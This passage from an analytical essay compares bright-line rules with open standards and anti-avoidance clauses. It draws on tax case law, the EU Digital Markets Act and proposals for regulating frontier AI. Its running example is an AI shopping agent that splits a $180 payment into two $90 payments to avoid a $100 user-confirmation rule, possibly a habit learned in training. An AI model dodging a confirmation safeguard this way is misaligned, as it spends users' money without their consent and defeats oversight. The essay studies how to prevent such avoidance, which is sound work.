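Raban thinks a vague standard can do better because it often repeats a norm that people already live by. Such norms are hard to word precisely because they depend on many facts, and how much each fact matters depends on the others. For example, whether a user wants to be asked about a $120 purchase depends on the seller, past purchases and what the user has just typed. Even Friedrich Hayek, who had long condemned vague legal formulas, wrote in 1973 that judges may be more predictable when generally held views of justice also bind them.

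The user who asked for lamps probably expects to hear about a price of $180 before the agent pays it, and the open wording protects that expectation. Under the $100 line, the user would have to know what the platform means by "single payment". Developers, however, get more certainty from the $100 line. Raban concedes that insurers and other sophisticated repeat players study the law in advance, and agent developers resemble the insurer more than its customer because they must accept the platform's policy before they can sell anything. The open wording therefore gives users more certainty partly by giving developers less. Muchmore warns that arguments for legal certainty are rarely neutral about who gains, and that applies to both sides here.

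Raban's argument also depends on there being a norm for the standard to copy. Payments have a rough one, because most people have some idea of when a human assistant should check before spending their money. There is no such norm for how much testing a frontier developer should do before releasing a model that might help someone make a weapon, so both the public and the company would find it much harder to predict what "reasonable care" requires. Raban adds that vague standards can hide arbitrary decisions and that applying them takes good faith and professional skill, which is a lot to expect of a reviewer with ten minutes for each agent.

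### What patching costs

The cost comparison based on Kaplow's model assumed that drafters write the rule once. If they have to patch it k times, at a cost of p each time, the rule is cheaper only when

D_r + k × p − D_s < n(a_s − a_r)

In the earlier illustration, the rule cost 90,000 more to draft than the standard, but each application cost 1 under the rule and 10 under the standard. Thirty patches at 5,000 each raise the difference in upfront cost to 240,000, which moves the break-even point from 10,000 applications to about 26,700. A platform with 20,000 applications would have saved money with an unpatched rule, but with the patches it pays 270,000 for the rule, compared with 210,000 for the standard.

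Changing other assumptions can affect the result more than the patches do. Each of the last four rows below makes one such change to the case with thirty patches.

| Assumption | Applications at which the rule breaks even |
|---|---|
| No patches | 10,000 |
| Thirty patches at 5,000 each | 26,700 |
| Patches make the rule harder to use, so applying it costs 4 | 40,000 |
| Published decisions make the standard easier to use, so applying it costs 5 | 60,000 |
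| Each gap costs users 20,000 before the platform closes it | 93,300 |
| Mistaken decisions under the standard cost 5 per application | 17,100 |

A platform with 100,000 applications is still better off with the rule in every row, though only narrowly when users' losses are counted. The cost of patching is therefore not enough on its own to reject a bright-line rule on a large platform. The figure of thirty patches is also a guess. The actual number depends on how much a workaround earns, and it may be far lower for a rule that few developers want to avoid. The calculation also assumes that the standard never needs amending.

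For frontier developers, the cost of each patch matters most. In the earlier example of a law that binds five companies and is expensive to apply as a standard, the rule broke even after 100 cases, or about a year. Thirty patches at 5,000 each raise that to 267 cases, or less than three years. But if each patch takes a new act of the legislature and costs 100,000, the rule needs more than 3,400 cases to break even, which would take 34 years.

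### Cautious developers and bold ones

A developer that cannot tell whether a feature is allowed may leave out something harmless. For example, most users would like an agent that reorders dog food when the bag runs low, but the developer may drop the feature because one customer in a thousand might complain. A platform can easily underestimate this loss because nobody sees the products that developers abandon.

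The platform can make guessing less risky by publishing examples, answering questions before launch, and warning a developer after an honest mistake instead of suspending its account. Some hesitation may even be useful. Muchmore thinks that pockets of legal uncertainty are often desirable, and cites work by Feldman and Lifshitz, who favour uncertainty where lawmakers want people to give the law less weight in their decisions. A developer that does not know exactly what is allowed has more reason to think about what its users want. This argument is reasonable for split payments, where hesitation does not harm users, but it is weak in the dog food case.

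Bold developers have the opposite fault of reading the standard in their own favour. The lockdown rule-breakers whom Meers and colleagues interviewed appealed to the spirit of the law to excuse themselves, and a developer paid by commission can do the same. McBarnet and Whelan themselves doubted that open standards would end creative compliance. In their 1999 book on creative accounting, they called law "complex and elusive, open to different interpretations", and its application to particular facts even more so. Lawyers can argue about purpose as well as wording, so the developer's lawyer might say that the policy exists to prevent unwanted purchases and that this user had asked for lamps.

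Supporters of standards can reply that such an argument is at least about the user. Picciotto would welcome taxpayers who justify their arrangements by their own reading of a tax law's purpose, because the dispute is then about policy instead of technicalities. A developer that split a payment to avoid a prompt will struggle to explain how this helped the user. The reply is fairly convincing for a small developer facing a reviewer, but less so for a frontier developer, which can afford to contest the meaning of "reasonable" for years.

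### When guidance hardens into rules

Developers under an open standard soon ask what it means, and every answer gives them something to design around. Korobkin described how rules drift towards standards and standards towards rules, and Schauer argues in *The Convergence of Rules and Standards* (2003) that this drift tends to make the two forms more alike in use. If so, the platform may end up with much the same requirements whichever wording it starts from.

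America's nursing-home rules grew this way, according to Braithwaite and Braithwaite. Homes that failed a broad standard complained that similar homes had passed. Consumer groups thought vague wording was unenforceable, and legislators blamed it for letting inspectors do too little. All of them asked for something more specific, so officials split one standard into two, and later split each of those into three. By 1986 there were over 500 standards. A platform will hear the same complaints. If it responds with a rule that users don't have to confirm subscriptions under $20, some developers will charge $19.99.

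Braithwaite's proposal to keep the detailed rules non-binding is meant to prevent this. The platform could say that subscriptions under $20 are usually fine and still act against one that renews for years after a free trial. A developer that had relied on the guidance would understandably feel cheated, because guidance gives certainty only to the extent that the platform sticks to it. Pinder thinks it possible but unlikely that the detail will drift into guidance, and points out that people need to read only the guidance that concerns them. But Pinder accepts that the benefits would probably be lost if taxpayers flooded the tax office with requests for rulings on obvious points. The experience of American nursing homes suggests that such pressure is normal.

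Cunningham (2007), in *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems" in Corporate Law*, argues that complex systems cannot fairly be called either rules-based or principles-based. Still, which form is binding matters when a new scheme appears. If the open standard binds, the platform can act against the $19.99 subscription immediately under its existing policy. If only the $20 line binds, the platform has to amend the policy first, and the developer keeps what it has earned in the meantime.

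## The case for rules backed by an anti-avoidance clause

A platform can also make both the rule and the standard binding by keeping the $100 line and adding an anti-avoidance clause. Tax authorities have worked this way for about ninety years. Most tax law consists of detailed rules, and in many countries officials may also disregard a transaction that follows the wording of those rules but defeats their purpose.

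### Evelyn Gregory's six-day company

The American version of this power grew out of *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a US Supreme Court case about an attempt to avoid tax on a dividend. Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which owned 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money, but if United had transferred them to her directly, she would have owed tax on their full value as a dividend.

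Gregory used an exemption for corporate reorganisations instead. It let a company move assets into a new company, and give its owners shares in the new one, without anyone paying tax. On 18 September 1928 she created Averill Corporation, and three days later United transferred its Monitor shares to it. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, took the Monitor shares and sold them for $133,333.33. She subtracted a cost of $57,325.45 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88, which the law taxed more lightly than a dividend. The tax authority said she had underpaid by about $10,000.

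The Board of Tax Appeals sided with Gregory, but an appeals court and then the Supreme Court ruled against her. In *Gregory v. Helvering*, the justices accepted that Averill was a valid company and that Gregory had followed the statute's terms. But the exemption was for rearranging a business, and Averill had never done any business. The justices called the plan "an elaborate and devious form of conveyance masquerading as a corporate reorganization".

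The justices also preserved the taxpayer's right to reduce tax, or avoid it entirely, by lawful means. If Gregory had really reorganised her business, her wish to save tax would not have mattered. They decided the case on whether she had done what the statute described, so they saw no need to rely on her motive. The same distinction would protect the developer whose agent looks for cheaper lamps to avoid a prompt.

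British judges took the opposite view in the same year. The Duke of Westminster had signed deeds promising annual sums to his gardener and other staff, who understood that they would not also claim their full wages. He claimed the sums as a deduction from his taxable income, which he could not have done with wages. The House of Lords allowed the deduction because the payments were, in legal form, not wages. British courts became less literal from the 1980s, but Parliament didn't enact a general anti-avoidance clause until 2013.

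### The mixing bowl

A court's power to look past the form of a transaction also affects how much detail the legislature has to write into the law. David Weisbach, an American tax scholar, made this argument in the 1999 article *Formalism in the Tax Law* and illustrated it with a scheme known as the mixing bowl.

Suppose one person owns land worth $1 million that cost $200,000, and another owns a painting worth $1 million that cost $400,000. If they swap, American law taxes the first on a gain of $800,000 and the second on a gain of $600,000. But the law generally lets people put property into a partnership, and take property out of it, without paying tax. So the two form a partnership, put in the land and the painting, and later each take out the other's property. They have made the swap but put off the tax until they sell what they received.

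Both partnership rules make sense for ordinary businesses. Abolishing them would have taxed people for starting a firm together, so Congress wrote more rules instead. In 1984 it gave the Treasury power to treat some of these arrangements as disguised sales. In 1989 and 1992 it taxed partners when the partnership gave property that one of them had put in to another within five years, and in 1997 it extended the period to seven. Two owners who want to swap property can still avoid the tax by waiting more than seven years. The rules also tax partners who open a real gallery, quarrel in its fourth year and leave with each other's property, even though they never planned a swap.

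Weisbach attributes this growth to the need to cover rare transactions. Kaplow's analysis suggests leaving rare cases out of a rule, since the detail would seldom be used. A speed limit can safely omit amphibious cars, because nobody will buy one to escape the limit. But if tax rules undertax a rare transaction, advisers will find it and sell it, and it will soon be common. A drafter who relies on rules alone must therefore specify how to tax transactions that hardly anyone would otherwise carry out. A standard doesn't need that detail, because people gain nothing from a strange transaction if a judge will tax it according to its substance.

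An anti-avoidance clause can therefore keep the rules short, because the drafter can write them for ordinary transactions and leave the strange ones to the clause. In 1994 the Treasury issued such a clause for partnerships. It lets officials recast a transaction if someone used a partnership mainly to cut tax in a way the partnership rules were not meant to allow. The platform could likewise leave split payments out of its $100 rule if developers gained nothing by splitting, since shops rarely divide a $180 bill of their own accord.

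In the earlier illustration, the rule cost 350,000 in total, with 100,000 applications and thirty patches. If the platform instead spent 10,000 drafting an anti-avoidance clause and 1,000 on each of 50 disputes about it, with no patches, the total would fall to 260,000. This assumes that all other developers can ignore the clause. If worrying about it added just 1 to the cost of every application, the total would rise to 360,000, and patching would be cheaper. The clause therefore has to be worded so that it covers deliberate avoidance without worrying ordinary developers.

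### One-sidedness and purpose

Critics object to two features of these clauses. The first is that only the government can invoke them. American courts generally hold taxpayers to the form they chose, so the quarrelling gallery partners cannot ask a judge to look at the substance of what happened. The clauses therefore correct only the errors that favour the taxpayer.

Supporters answer that taxpayers choose the form of a transaction in advance and can pick another if the tax is too high, while officials see it only afterwards. If taxpayers could invoke the clause too, anyone whom a rule treated harshly would argue about its purpose, and the rule would turn into a standard for everybody. This argument is persuasive for a company with tax advisers but much weaker for the gallery partners, who gave no thought to tax when they quarrelled. A platform could reduce the problem by granting exemptions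 in advance, for instance for a regular $140 electricity bill, while still refusing to let developers skip a prompt and argue about it later.

The other disputed feature is the test of purpose. Two people can carry out the same transaction and owe different amounts because one of them wanted to save tax. Good advisers can also document business reasons that had little to do with the decision. But without such a test, the clause would catch people who benefited from a gap in the rules by accident.

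Much depends on which purpose a judge considers. The judge can ask what the taxpayer actually intended, what a reasonable observer would infer from the taxpayer's steps, or whether the result fits the statute's purpose. The *Gregory* decision relied mainly on the statute's purpose. Inferred purpose is the best test for AI agents, because it also covers an agent that learned the habit of splitting during training. A reviewer could still see that the splits occur only above $100 and serve no other purpose.

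### The American, British and Canadian tests

Congress put the American courts' economic substance doctrine into the tax code in 2010, as section 7701(o). Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction counts only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax and the taxpayer also has a substantial non-tax purpose for it. Before then, some courts had required less. In the 1985 case Rice's Toyota World, an appeals court said that a transaction was a sham only if it had neither a business purpose nor a reasonable possibility of profit.

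Congress told judges to decide when the doctrine is relevant as if the section had never been enacted, so much of the uncertainty remains. But it added a severe penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer failed to disclose the transaction, and having acted reasonably is no defence.

The British general anti-abuse rule, in the Finance Act 2013, applies only if obtaining a tax advantage was a main purpose of an arrangement and the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the relevant tax law. Under this second condition, which lawyers call the double reasonableness test, a judge who finds a scheme unreasonable must still ask whether another person could reasonably disagree. If so, the rule does not apply. The barrister Graham Aaronson, whose 2011 report to the government led to the rule, wanted to protect ordinary, responsible tax planning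 from it.

Officials must also obtain an opinion from members of an independent advisory panel before they apply the rule. They need not follow the opinion, but a court must take it into account. In its first published opinion, in 2017, the panel considered a company that had rewarded its staff through a scheme involving gold bullion, a later form of the bonuses in shares and fine wine. The panel decided that the scheme was not a reasonable course of action.

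Canada has had a general anti-avoidance rule since 1988, and its Supreme Court applied it in 2023 to a case much like the orphan subsidiaries. A company called Deans Knight had about C$90 million of unused losses and other deductions. Canadian law stops a company from using old losses in a new business once someone acquires control of it, and measures control mainly by votes. An investor took only 35% of the votes, but it also took most of the equity and signed a contract that gave it much of the practical power of a controlling owner. Seven of the eight judges called this an abuse. Two years earlier, the court had refused to apply the rule to a Luxembourg company with a gain of more than C$380 million, because the majority thought Canada had accepted such arrangements when it signed a tax treaty.

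Parliament strengthened the rule in 2024. Previously it applied only if the taxpayer had acted primarily to save tax, but now saving tax need only be one of the main purposes. A serious lack of economic substance now tends to indicate abuse. Taxpayers who disclose a transaction can avoid the new penalty, and officials get three more years to challenge transactions that taxpayers don't disclose.

| Country | What makes an arrangement abusive | Outside check before use | Penalty |
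|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No meaningful economic change, or no substantial purpose, apart from tax | None | 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if undisclosed |
| United Kingdom | Saving tax was a main purpose, and nobody could reasonably call the arrangement reasonable | Opinion of an advisory panel | 60% of the tax advantage |
| Canada | Saving tax was a main purpose, and the result misuses or abuses the law | None | 25% of the tax benefit, avoidable by disclosure |

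All three would probably catch a routine that splits every price over $100, since it achieves nothing except avoiding the prompt. They would differ on closer cases. If a developer offered payment by instalments both because some users like it and because it avoids prompts, British officials would find it hardest to act.

### Do the clauses work?

Critics have long complained that nobody can predict how judges will use such powers. Blank and Staudt (2012), in *Corporate Shams*, tested this on nearly a thousand Supreme Court tax decisions going back to 1909. They selected the cases in which the government accused a corporation of abusing the tax law and used statistical models to find what the decisions had in common.

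The Court's decisions followed clearer patterns than most scholars had thought. It was more likely to find abuse when a transaction was highly complex, when the company's accounts to shareholders differed from what it told the tax authority, or when the company had asked for a large refund. Business purpose, which lawyers and policymakers often discuss, mattered less than they expected.

This weakens the claim that a broad clause leads to arbitrary decisions, but a pattern across a century of cases may not help someone planning a transaction next week. The Supreme Court also hears only a few unusual disputes, so lower courts may be less consistent. Lawyers on both sides could also exploit the pattern, as Blank and Staudt discuss. A company that knows judges distrust complexity and mismatched accounts can look for a simpler scheme and align its accounts.

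It is harder to say whether the clauses deter people. The American doctrine had existed for decades when companies began to "buy" buses, sewers and bridges from cities that kept full control of them, purely to deduct the assets' depreciation. Blank and Staudt cite the tax authority's estimate that taxpayers claimed more than $35 billion of deductions this way. The doctrine did not deter those companies, although it gave officials a way to challenge them. At the time, a company that lost could often expect to pay only the tax it already owed, plus interest, so it risked little by trying. Congress did not add the strict penalty until 2010.

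In Britain, official estimates of the tax lost to avoidance fell during the 2010s. But from 2014 the government could also make users of suspected schemes pay the disputed tax up front, and it steadily tightened its rules on the people who sold them. These changes make it hard to isolate the effect of the general rule. Few panel opinions have been published, but that could mean either that the rule deterred people or that officials were reluctant to use it. The tax figures also leave out the honest transactions that cautious companies gave up. There is therefore better evidence that judges can apply these clauses with some consistency than that the clauses change what people do.

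### Uncertainty, hindsight and the text

The main objection to an anti-avoidance clause is that it removes the certainty the rules were meant to provide. A developer who knows the $100 limit must also consider whether a reviewer might treat several payments as one. Supporters reply that this uncertainty falls mostly on people trying to stay just inside the limit, but that is true only if the clause is narrow. Under the British test, a developer would be safe if it could point to respectable opinion in its favour. If the clause instead barred any payment "contrary to the spirit of this policy", the developer could hardly tell which payments were allowed.

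Safe harbours can protect common practices. When Congress enacted section 7701(o), its tax staff explained that the section was not meant to disturb certain basic choices, such as whether to finance a company with debt or shares. But a safe harbour is itself a rule, and people will build schemes to fit inside it. The platform can reduce this risk by defining the protected conduct by what the user has agreed to rather than by another dollar figure.

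Authorities can also answer questions in advance. Canada's tax authority will rule on whether its general anti-avoidance rule applies to a proposed transaction. The American authority announced in 2010 that it would not rule on whether the economic substance doctrine was relevant to a transaction, and Britain has no formal clearance procedure for its rule. Refusing makes some sense, because scheme designers could submit one version after another until they found the limit of what was allowed. This is less of a risk for a platform that can withdraw an answer at short notice than for a tax authority, but answering 50,000 developers would cost a lot unless the platform published its answers.

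The objection about hindsight is that it is unfair for officials to decide that an arrangement was abusive after somebody has carried it out, perhaps years later and with a penalty. In 1928 Gregory could read the reorganisation rules but could not know what the court would decide in 1935. Later taxpayers at least knew that courts might look at substance. A platform can be fairer still by announcing the clause before it applies and imposing no penalty the first time it acts against a new kind of scheme. Waiving the penalty gives every inventive developer one attempt without a penalty, which seems acceptable for lamps but not for a frontier developer whose first attempt might cause a catastrophe.

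An independent panel addresses a different worry, that the authority will use the clause just to avoid losing, because panel members have no tax to collect. A platform that earns commission might do the opposite and never apply its clause to a developer with large sales. A panel like the British one would not fix that, because it considers only the cases that officials send it. Users would need a way to refer cases themselves.

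Textualists, who hold that courts should apply a statute's words as enacted, object to the whole practice. Their best recent case is *Summa Holdings*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2017. Congress had created a special type of export company to reduce tax, and separately allowed certain retirement accounts to own shares in such companies. The Benenson family used both provisions to move more than $5 million into two sons' accounts, far more than the sons could have contributed directly. The tax authority recast the payments as dividends followed by excessive contributions. The court rejected this because the family had done what Congress allowed, and Congress had never meant the export companies to have much substance.

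*Summa Holdings* is a fair warning that an authority can read "purpose" as whatever it wishes the legislature had written. Some exemptions exist to change behaviour, and a person who uses one is not abusing it. But the objection is weaker where the legislature has enacted the anti-avoidance clause itself, as in Britain and Canada, because a judge who applies the clause is following the text. On a platform, the developer accepts the clause as part of the contract.

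### An anti-circumvention clause for large platforms

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) contains a clause of this kind. The Act imposes specific duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms such as Apple's App Store and Google Search, to keep digital markets open and fair. *Scare screens and dark patterns*, a note by the German law firm Glade Michel Wirtz, describes this specificity as both a strength and a weakness.

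The drafters of the Digital Markets Act expected gatekeepers to look for gaps. Franck and Peitz (2023) write in *The Digital Markets Act and the Whack-A-Mole Challenge* that without an anti-circumvention clause, a gatekeeper forbidden to do one thing would find another way to the same result. The European Commission, which enforces the act, could update a duty only after a market investigation and within fixed limits, and adding a new duty would require amending the act. After either change, the gatekeeper could look for another way around the rules.

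Article 13 is meant to break this cycle. One paragraph forbids companies from splitting up their services to stay below the numerical thresholds that make them gatekeepers, a tactic very similar to splitting a payment. Another forbids any behaviour that undermines effective compliance with the main duties, whether through contracts, technology, interface design or any other means.

Neither paragraph gives a full test of circumvention, so Franck and Peitz propose one with three steps. Officials would identify the market effect a duty is meant to produce or prevent, study the effects of the suspicious practice, and decide whether the two are equivalent. Their main example is the ban on clauses that stop a business, such as a hotel, from charging less elsewhere than on a platform. Suppose the platform drops the clause but undercuts the hotel's own website. Franck and Peitz would treat this as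 equivalent only if guests cannot book directly, or if direct booking is a weak substitute for the platform. The same conduct could therefore be circumvention in one market and ordinary competition in another. They also think Article 13 cannot cover general fee increases or a complete redesign of a business, because judging these would be too hard and would exceed the powers the legislature delegated.

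A test based on effects avoids arguments about motive, but it takes more work to apply than the rule it protects. Split payments take little work to check, since a reviewer can see that splitting the payment removed a prompt the user would otherwise have received.

So far the Commission seems to have enforced the act without relying on Article 13. In April 2025 it issued its first two fines under the act, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. The Apple case concerned Article 5(4), which requires Apple to let app developers direct customers to offers outside the App Store free of charge. When the duty took effect in March 2024, Apple began to allow links to outside offers but imposed conditions. A link could lead only to the developer's own website, users saw a prominent warning, and Apple charged commission on purchases made within seven days of a click.

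The European Commission's *Case DMA.100109* (2025) rests its finding on Article 5(4) itself, although this looks like a textbook case for an anti-circumvention clause. Macfarlanes' *Brussels vs Big Tech*, a law firm's analysis of both decisions, describes the reasoning as largely textual but purposive where the text did not settle the question. For instance, Apple let developers choose between two sets of terms, only one of which allowed the links, and the Commission held that this choice defeated the act's purpose. The cases described in the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) also rest on the specific duties and not on Article 13.

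The reason is that officials who can show a breach of the specific duty don't have to prove circumvention as well. Reading the duty broadly catches many of the same workarounds, but it makes the rule less certain for every gatekeeper. Both companies have appealed, and if the EU's courts insist on a more literal reading, Article 13 will matter much more. The Commission did use the idea behind Article 13 in its remedy, when it ordered Apple not to do anything with an equivalent object or effect.

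The order did not end the dispute. A year later, the Coalition for App Fairness, which lobbies for app developers, accused Apple of delay, defiance and circumvention in its *DMA Health Check* (2026). The digital rights group EDRi goes further in *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?*, alleging deliberate circumvention by almost all gatekeepers. Both groups are campaigners, and their accusations don't separate circumvention from plain breach. But even on the official record, progress was slow. Apple took until August 2026, more than 29 months after the duties began to apply, to announce that it would drop a fee on each installation and lower its commission on in-app purchases from 1 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Apple caves on EU App Store fees to end the DMA fight*).

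Meta, by contrast, escaped a rule by actually changing how it ran its online marketplace. It removed business users from the service and asked the Commission to stop treating it as a gatekeeper service. The Commission agreed after finding that the marketplace had fewer than 10,000 active business users in 2024, which was below the threshold. Meta made the change to get below that threshold, but businesses that no longer sell through a service don't need protection from it.

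### A clause for the $100 rule

The platform can borrow from all of these laws. Its policy might read:

1. An agent must get the user's confirmation before any single payment over $100.
2. The platform may treat several payments as one if they pay for a single purchase, if dividing them left the user without a confirmation that one payment would have required, and if the division has no substantial reason apart from avoiding that confirmation.
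3. The platform judges the reason from how the agent and the seller behave. It does not have to prove what the developer intended.
4. Paragraph 2 does not apply if the user has already confirmed the total, or a spending limit that covers it.
5. A developer may ask whether paragraph 2 applies to a way of paying. The platform answers within five working days, publishes the answer without naming the developer, and keeps to it until it has given 30 days' notice of a change.
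6. Before applying paragraph 2, the platform obtains and publishes the opinion of an outside adviser. Users may refer cases to the adviser. The platform does not suspend a developer for a way of paying that it has not acted against before, unless the developer knew that it deprived users of confirmations.

Paragraph 2 applies to the developer who wrote a routine to split the price of the lamps. The user asked for a pair, and the agent placed one order with one shop, so this is a single purchase. One payment of $180 would have needed a confirmation, which the user never got. The shop would have accepted $180 at once, and the code splits only prices above $100. The platform can therefore treat the two payments of $90 as one of $180, which breaks paragraph 1. Sending them to two accounts would make no difference, since paragraph 2 does not depend on who receives the money.

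The developer might claim that smaller charges fail less often. A reviewer can check whether the agent also splits payments of $95 and whether larger charges do fail more often. If the agent learned to split payments in training, paragraph 3 would still let the platform correct it, but under paragraph 6 the developer would keep its account unless the developer knew about the splitting.

Now suppose the shop charges every customer, with or without an agent, for each lamp as it ships, and the agent only placed the order. The lamps are still a single purchase, and the user still missed a confirmation. But the shop split the bill for its own reasons, so paragraph 2 does not apply and the developer has complied.

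That result is fair to the developer, but it leaves the user with an unexpected bill for $180. The clause does not apply, because nobody was avoiding the rule. The platform would have to amend paragraph 1 to cover the total price of an order, and it should do so soon, since a developer could start deliberately sending its agents to shops that bill this way. If the developer's code ranked those shops first whenever a price passed $100, a reviewer could use that as evidence under paragraph 3. Avoidance would be much harder to prove if the only sign were that the agent bought from them more often than chance would suggest.

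## The case for starting with principles and adding rules later

The anti-avoidance clause for the $100 rule can work because the platform already has a fair idea of which payments users want to approve. Nobody knows nearly as much about how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, or what a developer should do when a test finds them. If a legislature prescribes the wrong test, an anti-avoidance clause won't help, because a developer can follow the rule in good faith and still release a dangerous model.

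Schuett and colleagues therefore want governments to write principles first and turn them into rules as they learn. Their 2024 chapter makes the fullest argument for this order in regulating frontier AI.

### Three recommendations

They would begin with a law that requires frontier developers to keep risks at an acceptable level, or to make their systems safe and secure. A few requirements could be rules from the start, such as a list of the information developers must report. Most requirements should stay broad for now, even those in voluntary technical standards.

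Regulators and independent outside bodies would then closely monitor how developers apply the principles. Regulators would need the power to demand information and correct bad practices. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. The outside bodies would test models and check whether each company had followed its own policies.

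The last recommendation is to urgently build up regulators' expertise, so that they can eventually judge a safety case without outside help. The other two recommendations depend on this one, because if nobody competent is checking, a developer decides for itself what "acceptable" means.

Schuett and colleagues intend this approach only for frontier AI companies. They recommend something less onerous for most AI systems, which pose smaller and better understood risks.

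### How precise, and who fills in the detail

Schuett and colleagues choose the degree of precision separately for each requirement, using two sets of questions.

One set of questions determines the upper limit on precision. It covers how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows which specific behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and whether the companies' interests match the public's. Poor understanding lowers the limit, while a strong need for certainty usually raises it. If the companies' interests differ from the public's, the drafter needs either a precise rule or close oversight.

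The other set helps decide whether the legislature, a regulator or a body that publishes technical standards should supply the detail. It covers who has the expertise, how often the text will need changing, and how easily each body can change it. It also covers each body's own interests, since a standards body full of industry representatives may neglect harm to everyone else. Finally, it covers whether whoever delegates the work can supervise it or take it back. That control matters a good deal in the EU, where the law presumes that a company complies if it follows certain official technical standards, so whoever writes those standards largely decides what the law requires.

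Schuett and colleagues apply the questions to nine safety practices from a 2023 British government paper. One is a type of safety framework they call a responsible capability scaling policy. In it, a developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, promises to test for them, and sets out the protections it would add if it found them. The developer also promises to pause development if it cannot put those protections in place.

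Too little is known to write very precise legal requirements, such as ones that set the danger levels and say which tests to run and when. The risks are poorly understood and change quickly, there is no agreed best practice for the tests, and experts disagree widely about which protections suit which abilities. The companies' interests still differ from the public's, so the framework calls for oversight instead of precise rules.

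The companies also have most of the expertise and private information about their models. Detailed rules would probably need changing faster than a legislature, regulator or standards body could change them. Schuett and colleagues conclude that the law should require companies to write a framework and describe its purpose and main parts, while regulators supervise what the companies write. They think the law could be at least as specific as the commitments that 16 companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

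The same questions suggest that reporting duties can be quite specific and that a regulator can write them. Governments already know roughly what information they need, many developers publish similar documents, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold information. Security falls in between, because attacks on AI systems are a new subject but national security agencies know a lot about protecting secrets.

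Safety testing illustrates how much the approach relies on a capable regulator. Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the techniques testers use to bring out a model's full capabilities. The company that built the model usually knows best which techniques work on it. It could run every test on an official list, use weak elicitation, and report that the model seemed safe. A broad duty to test adequately would address this only if the regulator could recognise weak elicitation.

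### The price of waiting

The earlier example of a law that binds five companies can show when delaying a rule saves money. The companies apply the law 100 times a year. Each application costs 1,000 under a standard and 100 under a rule. Drafting costs 10,000 for the standard and 100,000 for the rule. If the legislature writes the rule at once, the first year costs 110,000. If it starts with a standard and writes the rule at the end of the year, the first year costs 210,000.

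Waiting costs 100,000 more, but a rule written early is more likely to be wrong. Let q be the chance that it is wrong, and h the harm it does in the year before the legislature replaces it, at a cost of another 100,000. Let g be the harm that developers do in the same year by stretching the principle. If the later rule is sure to be right, waiting is cheaper when

q(100,000 + h) > 100,000 + g

Suppose the early rule has an even chance of being wrong. If developers do no harm under the principle, waiting is better when h exceeds 100,000. If they do 50,000 in harm, h has to exceed 200,000. A badly designed form may never do that much damage, but a safety test that misses a dangerous ability easily could.

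Close oversight keeps g low. If unsupervised developers do as much harm under the principle as they would under a wrong rule, waiting to write a rule is never better than writing one now, even if the early rule is certain to be wrong. A government that adopts principles but delays oversight may therefore do worse than one that writes a mediocre rule.

### Seven assumptions, two years on

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice, and accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if any of them fails.

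| Assumption in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change fast | Still changing fast, but legislatures have named the main harms |
| Many safety practices are new | Weaker for reporting than for tests and protections |
| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | No clear change |
| Developers' interests differ from the public's | Probably stronger |
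| Regulators lack expertise and information | Still a serious problem, at least in California |
| Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can prescribe them | Largely untested for AI |
| Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Stronger for the largest companies |

When they wrote, the frontier models were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, and risk assessments had found that existing models did not meaningfully increase the danger of biological attack. Developers have since replaced all three models, so a rule written around them would now be outdated. Legislators have become clearer about which harms they fear, as the American state laws show, but naming a harm is much easier than knowing which test or safeguard would prevent it.

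California's law sets fixed deadlines for incident reports but lets developers write their own safety frameworks, which fits the view that reporting was ready for rules. Legislators may have thought the science was too young for detailed rules, although companies would also lobby for this arrangement.

If a model earns $500 million a year, the threshold in the Illinois law, a month's delay to add a safeguard would cost its developer over $40 million in sales. That gives the developer a strong reason to decide that the safeguard is unnecessary. A company with that much revenue can also afford plenty of lawyers, so it can handle a vague duty more easily than a small company can.

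Whether regulators have enough expertise is a bigger worry. Schuett and colleagues advised broad duties overseen by a specialist supervisor. The California offices that receive incident reports and enforce the law are not that kind of supervisor, so California has followed the advice on broad duties more closely than the advice on oversight. The EU does have a specialist AI Office.

The hardest assumption to check is that regulators can judge practices they could not have prescribed. It is plausible, because readers can often find flaws in arguments they could not have written. But a safety case may fail because the company left something out, and a regulator needs to know the subject well to notice the omission.

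American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite order, starting with detailed rules and moving towards broader requirements from the 1990s because the rules had burdened operators without preventing accidents such as Three Mile Island. Regulators know less about AI than the companies do, but Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry because the technology came from the military.

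### Eleven principles and several thousand pages

British financial regulation offers a longer test of whether officials can supervise powerful companies through broad principles. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated British financial firms until 2013, had eleven Principles for Businesses. Among other things, they required firms to act with integrity, take due care and treat customers fairly. The FSA promoted itself as a principles-based regulator, but it had a rulebook of several thousand pages.

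*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) supports such a mixture. It gives the example of a rule that brokers must carry out any order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day. A broker could avoid the rule by combining small orders into one of 10,000 or more, much as the developer in the lamp case avoided a threshold by splitting a payment. A principle of fair treatment would cover this, but brokers and officials might disagree about what is fair. A longer rule with definitions and exceptions would be more certain than the principle, but would create new gaps.

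The Principles also came out of a struggle for control between regulators. The FSA's predecessor shared its job with several self-regulatory bodies, and in 1992 it issued ten principles that applied to every authorised firm, mainly to strengthen its own position. The FSA later based its eleven Principles on those ten.

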